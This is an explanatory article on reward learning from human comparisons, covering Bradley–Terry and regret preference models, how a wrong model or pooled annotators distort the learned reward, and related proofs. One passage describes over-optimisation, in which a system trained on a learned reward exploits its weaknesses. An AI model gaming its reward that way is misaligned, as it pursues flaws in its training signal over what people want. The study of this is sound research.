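# The gap between assumed and actual human preference models in reward learning

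## How a reward function is inferred from people's choices

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from the choices they make. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome of a task, with higher numbers for the more desired ones. Engineers can then train a system to behave in ways that earn a high total. The approach exists because most goals are hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is not clear how to define a good result in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but a person who watches two attempts can usually tell which went better.

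The best-known form of learning from people's choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward, or directly on preferences, learned from human judgements. Developers use it for chatbots, simulated robots and game-playing programs. In every version, the learner receives only people's choices, not the reward function behind them. The field mostly takes for granted that people have a reward function, which is an idealisation. To infer the reward from the choices, the learner needs a rule for how people choose, given their reward function, and designers have to assume that rule. If people choose by a different rule, the learner infers a wrong reward.

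### Tasks, values and segments

A sequential task has a few standard parts. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a vehicle's place on a map. An action is something the system can do there, such as moving one square north. Each step, from a state through an action to the next state, earns a reward, which may be negative. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point until the task ends. (Many systems also discount, that is, count later rewards for less, which complicates the formulas without changing the ideas.)

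A state also has a value, written $V^*(s)$, which is the expected return from that state onward if every decision is optimal. A state's value often differs from its reward. For example, a square next to the goal may give no reward but still have a high value, because a large reward is one move away. Similarly, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and deciding optimally afterwards. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the optimal advantage of the action. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is the expected return lost by taking that action once instead of a best one.

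People usually compare segments, which are short sequences of states and actions, rather than whole tasks, and they do so without seeing any rewards. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. They could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers dropped the pairs that contractors could not compare.

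Comparisons of language-model answers fit the same scheme. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action, so a segment is usually a single step.

### The learning step

Write $r$ for the person's hidden reward function and $\hat r$ for the learner's current guess. The data are triples: two segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and a label $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$, which is $(1,0)$ if the person preferred $\sigma_1$, $(0,1)$ if the person preferred $\sigma_2$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. A preference model supplies the probability $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ that someone whose reward function was $\hat r$ would prefer $\sigma_1$. The learner then searches for the $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

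$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

Each comparison adds a penalty, which is larger the less probable the person's choice was under the current guess, $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ implies a 98% chance that the person picks one option, the penalty is about 0.02 if they picked it and about 4 if they picked the other. If $\hat r$ implies 50:50, the penalty is 0.69 either way. In practice $\hat r$ is usually a neural network, fitted through many small adjustments to its parameters. Economists have long fitted choice data in much the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the procedure as maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit model, with segments as the alternatives.

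The loss has no value for any $\hat r$ until $P$ is specified, so it cannot be minimised. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) summarises all its main competing algorithms as minimising this same loss. They differ only in how they compute the preference probabilities. Two learners can therefore infer different rewards from identical answers by the same person.

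### The Bradley–Terry formula and its origin

Nearly everyone fills the blank with a formula much older than RLHF. Suppose each option $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}}, \qquad \lambda_i = \log \pi_i$$

The right-hand expression is the logistic function of $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$, so the log-odds of preferring option $i$ to option $j$ equal the difference between their scores. The probability of preferring option $i$ is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 98% if its score is higher by 4. When the scores are functions of reward, machine-learning papers often write this model as a Boltzmann distribution, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

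The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the model in the 1920s for chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to tests of taste, smell and colour. These tests have no natural measuring scale, and tasters tire quickly, so one can sensibly ask them about only two samples at a time.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a deeper argument for the Bradley–Terry model in 1959. His choice axiom holds that the relative odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows how the formula follows from this axiom. If the strength $\pi_i$ of option $i$ is defined as the probability of choosing it from the full set, then the probability of choosing $i$ from any smaller set is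 $\pi_i$ divided by the total strength of that set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model also implies that odds multiply. If a person prefers A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, the model requires odds of 6 to 1 for A over C.

The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived by assuming that a person perceives each option's score with a random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, the result is exactly Bradley–Terry. If they follow a bell curve, the result is a rival model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. As Hamilton and colleagues note, the two models usually give very similar fits, so the exact shape of the error distribution is seldom the problem.

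Bradley found that the Bradley–Terry model usually fitted data from food technology and consumer testing. In one taste test with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, he compared it with a less restrictive model that gave every pair its own probability, and saw no reason to doubt the Bradley–Terry model. This success carries over only partly to reward learning. In a taste test, the statistician estimates a separate score for each product without asking what the score consists of. In reward learning, a segment's score has to be calculated from the reward function, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not specify how.

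### Three candidates for the score

Christiano and colleagues scored each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards received within it:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The Bradley–Terry formula became the standard choice. *RENEW* (2026) still applies it to trajectory segments, to correct a learned simulator, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for training reward models on language-model answers.

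Knox and colleagues object that partial return ignores where a segment starts and where it leaves things at the end. They picture one car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward so far, so it has the higher partial return, and they suspect that most readers would prefer the second. Their alternative score is regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible decisions:

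$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Lower regret is better, so regret enters the logistic function with a negative sign. A segment that contains only optimal actions has zero regret.

The change in expected return also looks past the segment's end, but it scores what happened where regret scores what the decision-maker chose:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

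When every action has a certain result, the change in expected return is exactly the negative of regret, so the two models make identical predictions. Their predictions can differ when results depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 50 with a probability of one in a hundred, an expected loss of 0.5. If someone buys a ticket and wins, the segment's partial return and change in expected return are both 49. Its regret is still 0.5, because buying was a mistake regardless of the draw. If the alternative is a segment in which the person doesn't buy a ticket, the partial return and change in expected return models both predict almost with certainty that people will prefer the winning segment, while the regret model gives a 62% probability that they will prefer the other one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and how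 the interface presents the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues therefore treat regret and change in expected return as separate models in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

All three models apply the logistic function to a difference in scores. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) writes the partial return and regret models as a single formula that sums a quantity over the steps of each segment. That quantity is the reward in the partial return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model.

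Partial return and regret give the same probabilities when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The segments' values at the start then cancel, and no value remains after the end. Single answers from a language model come close to this case because both answers respond to the same prompt and training usually treats the exchange as over once the answer is complete. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that single-step tasks effectively remove the differences between the preference models. Partial return and regret differ most for short clips cut from the middle of a longer task.

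### An example with two moves

A small example, adapted from one by Knox and colleagues, shows how large the disagreement can be. A vehicle on a grid is five moves from its goal. Each move has a reward of −1 and the task ends at the goal, so the value of any square is minus its distance from the goal. In one segment the vehicle makes two moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes two moves away from it.

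| Segment | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two moves away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 | −4 |

The second segment's regret is the best return available from its start, −5, minus the sum of the segment's own return and the best return available from its end, −2 − 7 = −9, which gives 4. The partial return model scores the two segments equally and predicts a 50:50 split. Under the regret model, the log-odds are 4, so it predicts that people choose the segment that approaches the goal about 98% of the time. Because the task is deterministic, using the change in expected return also gives 98%.

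The 98% depends on the scale of the rewards. If each move reduced the return by only 0.5, the figure would be 88%. Researchers sometimes add a "temperature" parameter to control how noisy the choices are, but Knox and colleagues note that rescaling the reward has the same effect when choices are noisy. The 50:50 prediction holds at every scale because rescaling the rewards keeps the two partial returns equal.

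If people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return, it will see them favour the segment that approaches the goal by 98 to 2. The learner can make those choices probable only by inferring a reward function under which that segment earns about 4 more than the other. Spread evenly over two moves, this means each move towards the goal earns about 2 more than each move away. The true reward function gives both kinds of move a reward of −1, so the learner has inferred the wrong reward function even though it fits the data perfectly.

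### The modelling gap and its neighbours

The modelling gap is the difference between the preference model a learner assumes and the way people actually turn their reward function into choices. It is the reward-learning form of what statisticians call misspecification, where a model cannot describe how the data arose. Three other sources of error are easily confused with it, but each can occur even when the preference model is exactly right.

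Scarce data is the most familiar source of error. With a few hundred comparisons, many reward functions fit about equally well, and the learner may settle on a poor one. More comparisons reduce that error, but not the error caused by assuming the wrong preference model. In the two-moves example, a million further answers would only make the learner more certain that moves towards the goal earn 2 more than moves away.

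A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data from a preference model would determine it well enough to show which behaviour is best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that pairwise choices under Bradley–Terry reveal only differences in reward. Whether differences are enough depends on the task and the score, as later proofs make precise. If the reward is not identifiable, the learner is left with several candidates and no evidence to choose between them, even with unlimited data. This problem is distinct from a modelling gap, which can lead the learner to a single, wrong candidate.

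Over-optimisation arises later, when a system trains on the learned reward. The learned function is most reliable for behaviour like that in the comparisons, so a system searching for high reward may find unusual behaviour that the function overrates. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training and reported that this kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. New comparisons correct the function for the kinds of behaviour the system has started to produce, but a learner with the wrong preference model will misinterpret the new comparisons too.

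### Which assumptions can fail

Researchers of sequential tasks have examined the score more closely than any other assumption, but people may also judge by things that none of the three formulas includes. For language models, Lambert's *Preference Data* lists an answer's length, its formatting, how it begins, and whether it flatters the reader. If annotators favour long answers without valuing length itself, a learner that treats every choice as evidence of reward will attach reward to length. People may also switch criteria from one pair to the next. Bradley observed that when his model fitted badly, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Such switching can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, and no single set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

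The logistic formula also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between the options' scores grows. At a difference of 10, it predicts about one "wrong" choice in 22,000. But annotators misclick and lose concentration on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. With that correction, a prediction of 98% becomes 93%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. Without it, a few careless answers to easy questions would pull the estimated rewards closer together.

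When a score involves the future, the person's beliefs matter. Regret and change in expected return both use the optimal value $V^*$, which is correct only for someone who knows how the task works and what the best decisions would bring. A person who mistakenly thinks the goal is in the opposite direction will prefer the segment that moves away from it, and a learner that assumes accurate beliefs will infer that this person dislikes the goal. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a score called the bootstrapped return, which replaces the optimal value with the person's own expectations about future reward.

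A person may have accurate beliefs about everything they see and still overlook an option. Suppose that, in the two-moves example, a tunnel behind the vehicle leads to the goal, so the vehicle can finish the task by moving away twice and then going through the tunnel. The segment that moves away is now optimal, the other has a regret of 2, and the regret model gives an 88% probability that a person chooses moving away. Someone who never noticed the tunnel will still choose the segment that heads straight for the goal. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this will be less true where people lack expertise. Each choice also compares only the pair shown. Lambert points out that a preferred answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

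Finally, most learners pool the answers of many people as if one person had given them all. Bradley reports an example from the 1952 paper in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first taster chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When their answers were pooled, the three diets looked much alike, with the first slightly behind, even though it was the second taster's clear favourite. Analysing the tasters separately showed that most of the variation came from their disagreement. A statistician can check for this when there are two known tasters, but in a large preference dataset the groups of annotators are usually unknown. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

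## Proofs about what reward a wrong preference model recovers

In the two-moves example, the learner assumed the wrong score and still found a reward function that fitted the choices perfectly. Often no such reward function exists, and the Bradley–Terry formula gets some choice probabilities wrong whatever rewards the learner gives the options. Fitting still returns a reward function, and several proofs establish which one. Most of these proofs treat each option as a single item with its own reward, like one of several answers to a prompt, so the examples below use three options, A, B and C.

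### Which choices a reward function can reproduce

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data, without supposing that anyone has a reward function. Each record consists of a context (such as a prompt), a preferred option and a rejected one. Within one context, let $n_{ab}$ be the number of records in which option $a$ beat option $b$. The data then determine a preference probability for every pair that people compared:

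$$\omega_{ab} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_{ab} + n_{ba}}$$

If A won 80 of its 100 comparisons with B, this probability is 80%. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce all of these probabilities if and only if the options in each context can have positive strengths $\pi$ that satisfy

$$\frac{n_{ab}}{n_{ba}} = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}$$

for every compared pair, and the reward of option $a$ is then $\log \pi_a$. The left-hand side is the odds of $a$ over $b$. So if one multiplies the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, every strength cancels and the product must be 1. This is the rule that odds multiply, applied to a loop.

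Ordinary data can break the rule. Suppose half the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A's reward 2 above B's and B's 2 above C's, while the other half choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69%, and A beats C 74%. If the pooled data fit a Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures would imply 83% for the third. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones, even if each person follows the model perfectly.

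Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of generating data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. For each context, one draws the preferred option from a "good" source and, independently, the rejected option from a "bad" source. The reward that fits is the logarithm of the ratio of an option's probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. Data in which someone wrote each preferred answer by editing the rejected one clearly violates independence. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model may not fit, but not as proof, because a Bradley–Terry model can still reproduce the preference probabilities in some data without this independence.

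### The closest fit

When no exact fit exists, the learner finds the nearest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = C + Z \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega \,\|\, P_{\hat r}\big)\Big]$$

Neither $C$ nor $Z$ depends on the reward. The average runs over pairs of options, each weighted by how often people compared it, whoever won. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability stands in for another. If people choose an option with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, it is

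$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise.

The proof is mostly a matter of grouping all the records for a pair, in both orders, and working out their average penalty. Part of that penalty comes from the randomness of people's choices, and no reward function can remove it. The rest is the divergence, so minimising the loss means minimising the weighted average divergence. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that this is an instance of a general result about maximum likelihood that goes back to the econometrician Halbert White (1982).

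If an exact fit exists, the learner can bring the divergence to zero on every compared pair, and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the weights determine which pairs the learner fits more closely. The learned reward then depends on which comparisons the designers collected, even with unlimited data. The theorem concerns closeness in choice probabilities and does not limit how far the learned reward can be from the person's actual reward function, as the two-moves example showed.

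Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with 16 items. They built two sets of preference probabilities with the same closest Bradley–Terry fit, which was exact for the first set but not for the second. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the typical error in the learned reward, measured against that fit, fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the first set and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the second. The error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second.

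The closest fit has a property that makes small examples easy to solve. Let $w(a,c)$ be how often people compare $a$ with $c$, $p(a,c)$ the probability that they prefer $a$, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each option $a$,

$$\sum_{c} w(a,c)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c} w(a,c)\,p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. The fitted model therefore matches each option's total number of wins, even if its prediction for every pair is wrong.

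### A cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. The odds around this loop multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 instead of 1, so no reward function fits. If the dataset contains every pair equally often, each option wins 80% of its comparisons with one rival and 20% with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal rewards reproduce these overall win rates, so the learner gives all three options the same reward. It then predicts 50:50 for each pair, which is off by 30 percentage points.

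Now suppose nobody compares C with A. The model can fit the other two pairs exactly by setting A's reward log 4 (about 1.39) above B's and B's the same amount above C's, which puts A's reward about 2.77 above C's. The learner then predicts that people would choose A over C 94% of the time, when they would actually choose C 80% of the time. This error can't be detected from the data, because the model fits every observed comparison exactly.

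The result changes gradually between these cases, and beyond them:

| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Reward of A minus reward of C | Predicted chance of choosing A over C (actual: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 94% |
| Half as many | 0.61 | 65% |
| Equally many | 0 | 50% |
| Twice as many | −0.49 | 38% |

Option A can therefore receive the highest or the lowest learned reward depending on which pairs the designers ask people to compare, even if the people and their preferences stay the same. A system trained to maximise that reward would behave differently in each case.

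Equal sampling does not solve the problem in general, although it gave the one sensible answer in the example above. Okahara and colleagues explain why by splitting the log-odds for all pairs into a part that differences in score can express and a cyclic part. The example was entirely cyclic, and equal sampling correctly returned a score part of zero. But suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with log-odds of 3 (about 95%). The score part then puts A 2 above B and B 2 above C, and the cyclic part adds 1 to each step from A to B to C and back to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally sampled comparisons makes each of the two gaps 2.36 instead. The model is fitted to probabilities, and the logistic function compresses differences in log-odds near 100%, so the cyclic part changes the sizes of the fitted rewards, though in this case it does not change their order.

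### Pooling people who disagree

A dataset of comparisons can contain a cycle even if every person in it is consistent. For example, if three groups of equal size rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Okahara and colleagues report that such mixtures are a common explanation for cycles in comparison data.

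Disagreement can also distort the reward when majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that everyone answers without error. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. If all pairs are sampled equally, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), and C wins 20%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons matches those totals by putting B's reward about 0.31 above A's and A's about 1.24 above C's, so B gets the highest reward even though most people prefer A to B.

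| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

So the learner ranks B first and wrongly predicts that most people prefer it to A. The comparisons with C cause this error. B's unanimous victory over C raises its total, which under the formula necessarily raises it against A as well. If comparisons of A with B made up more than half of the dataset, with the rest split evenly, A would come first.

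Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The problem is that the mix of comparisons used in fitting determines the winner, and the designer may not notice that there was a choice to make.

### The Borda count theorem

The order B, A, C in that example follows a general rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the learner's input. The annotator's identity is one case. Others are the criterion that a rater was told to apply, the day of the week, and momentary errors of judgement. They prove that a Bradley–Terry learner ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that, in their version, scores each option by its average probability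 of beating the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal A} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the pooled probability of preferring $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a learner that can give each option any reward at all. The argument runs by contradiction. Suppose $a$ wins more often than $b$ but gets a reward that is no higher. Since both face the same rivals equally often, the fitted model would predict at least as many wins for $b$ as for $a$. But the closest fit has to match the actual totals, in which $a$ has more. (The published proof also covers learners that penalise large rewards, which guarantees a solution even when some option always wins.)

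The last assumption matters for sequential tasks. A learner that scores segments by partial return cannot choose each segment's reward freely, because segments that share a step also share that step's reward. The closest-fit theorem still applies, but the learned reward may not rank segments by Borda count. A large neural network that scores answers to a prompt comes closer to meeting the assumption, though sharing parameters across prompts still constrains its rewards.

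The Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's reward for an option with that option's percentile among all the options, then averaging the percentiles over people. Percentiles ignore how much better one option is than the next, so pooling discards the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority avoid a small annoyance, but poorer students lose information they badly need. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) also describes how the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. This bias is not always harmful, because a rule that gave full weight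 to strong preferences would favour whoever held the most extreme ones.

The natural alternative is to rank options by their average reward across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count gives the same order if people's rewards vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently between options. They also show that outside such cases, no fixed procedure can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from having A instead of B. If the other 40% lose 1, A is better on average by 0.2. If they lose 10, A is worse on average by 3.4. When people answer without error, the comparisons split 60 to 40 in both cases, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two cases. Shirali and colleagues conclude that anonymous comparisons also do not determine the average reward when annotators choose noisily.

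They also extend the theorem to unequal sampling. If the designers draw the options for comparison from some distribution, the learner ranks by a Borda count in which frequently drawn rivals weigh more. Their result is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size have these rewards for three answers:

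| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, DPO favours the second answer over the first, but at 4% it favours the first. A few comparisons with the third answer are enough to change the ranking because the two groups almost cancel out when people compare the first two answers directly, splitting 49.8 to 50.2. For a single person, noisier choices only rescale the learned reward, but in this pooled example with equal sampling, doubling the temperature reverses the order of the first two answers.

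Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey to show that such reversals can arise from real opinions. The survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. For each of three political groups, they estimated a reward for each of the four possible replies. With uniform sampling, the Borda count put the third reply first, although every group ranked it second or third. The fourth reply, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A moderate change in sampling also changed the Borda winner. The rewards are estimates from a choice model, and nobody trained a system on them. The exercise shows that real divisions of opinion are large enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't measure how often the effect occurs in RLHF.

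Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a more realistic test with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged part of it by which answer was more helpful and part by which was less harmful, and a learner trained on both parts is not told which criterion applied. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both. The intermediate result fits the theorem, but almost any way of blending the two criteria would also have produced one.

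Voting theory also shows that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. In the 60–40 example, suppose the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B. B's share of wins falls from 70% to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A, still at 60%, comes first. An annotator who understood the system could manipulate the reward in this way, and the learner could not distinguish the false answers from sincere ones.

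### Why comparisons alone do not reveal types of annotator

If pooling causes the distortion, one remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group. Methods for doing this exist, but they need data with enough information to recover the separate rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that one pairwise choice per person is not enough, even with infinitely many people.

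Their proof is a two-line counterexample. Let each person's reward be a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length and its politeness, with a list of weights $\beta$. Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has the exact opposite, $-\beta$. For two answers whose features differ by $d$, the pooled probability of choosing the first is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top d) = \tfrac12$$

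because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. The result is 50:50 for every pair of answers and every $\beta$. A population split between lovers and haters of long answers gives the same data as one split over politeness, or one in which nobody cares about either.

The impossibility depends on collecting only one two-way choice from each person. One of two ways around it is to ask each person to pick the best of three or more answers. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that the distribution of weights in the population is then identifiable. The theorem requires that the answers' features vary enough in every direction, that the answers shown do not depend on who sees them, and that very large weights are sufficiently rare. It still assumes that each person chooses by a logistic formula with a reward linear in known features, so the method removes the confusion between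 groups but leaves the gap between the assumed and actual preference models.

The other way is to collect many comparisons from each person. If the pairs are varied enough, a person's choice probabilities determine that person's weights. But this takes at least as many different pairs as there are weights, which is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features. The proof also treats the probabilities as known, whereas an annotator gives only single answers, so each person would have to answer even more questions.

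*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce the same even split between two options in an anonymous dataset. In the first, half the people firmly prefer each option. In the second, everyone wavers and is equally likely to choose either option on a given day. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form forces them to pick. Firm disagreement calls for separate rewards for the two camps, wavering calls for more careful averaging, and forced choices call for a "no preference" button. Asking the same person the same question twice gives only limited information about which case applies.

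Asking people the same question twice can show whether they hold firm, opposing opinions. If firm opinions are evenly split, two different people disagree half the time, but one person always gives the same answer. If people waver or pick at random, the rate of disagreement between people equals the rate at which one person's answers differ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates equals half of the lasting disagreement, which they define as the variance between people in their average answer, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. Repeating the question does not distinguish wavering from forced picks, which requires an option to abstain. The proof also assumes that one person's two answers are independent given that person's lasting preference. Someone who repeats a remembered answer for consistency will look firmer than they are.

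## Proofs about how far small modelling errors distort the reward

No preference model will match people exactly, so designers have to hope that a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Some theorems support this hope and others seem to refute it. The theorems measure error differently and allow different reward functions.

### Ignoring a few random answers

Suppose a person follows the Bradley–Terry model in 90% of comparisons and answers at random in the other 10%. Christiano and colleagues built such an allowance into their learner, but suppose that this learner leaves it out. If one option's reward is higher by $d$, the person chooses it with probability

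$$p = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

and the learner infers a difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| True difference in reward | Choice rate without random answers | Choice rate with random answers | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The modelling error shifts choice rates by at most 5 percentage points and never changes which option people choose more often. But it makes the learner underestimate reward differences, by about a tenth when the true difference is 1 and by more than half when it is 6. The learner never infers a difference greater than log 19, or about 2.94, however large the true difference is.

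The uneven shrinkage matters when a system adds rewards. Suppose a robot has time for either one large job, worth 6 more than doing nothing, or five small jobs, each worth 1 more than doing nothing. People have compared each kind of job only with doing nothing. The large job is worth more, 6 to 5, but the learned totals are 2.90 for the large job and 4.43 for the five small ones, so the robot does the small jobs. It would do so even if it had time for only four. Asking people to compare the large job with all five small ones would expose the mistake, since they would choose the large job 71% of the time.

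A wrong noise level does much less damage, because it only rescales the rewards. If the person's choices follow $\sigma(d/2)$ and the learner assumes $\sigma(d)$, the learner infers 3 for the large job and 0.5 for each small one. The totals, 3 and 2.5, are in the right order. Random answers have a different effect because they add as much error to easy comparisons as to hard ones.

Allowing for random answers helps only if the assumed rate is about right. If the learner assumes 10% and the true rate is 5%, it infers a reward difference of 1 as 1.07, which is close. But when one option is better by 6, people choose it in 97.3% of comparisons, and the learner's model cannot produce a rate above 95%. To get as close as it can, the learner makes the inferred difference as large as the training procedure allows.

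The link function converts a difference in reward into a choice probability. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the trained system, and develops training methods that do not assume a particular link. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports a test in which the true link was linear. Most of the methods that assumed a logistic link performed significantly worse than they did when the true link was logistic.

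### A tiny model error with a large reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the question in general form for inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner observes a person's actions instead of asking for comparisons. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner assumes that a person whose reward function has parameters $\theta$ follows the policy $\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)$, but the person actually follows $\pi^*(a \mid s;\theta)$. The learner chooses the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the observed actions most probable. With the right model, it would have chosen the true parameters, $\theta^*$.

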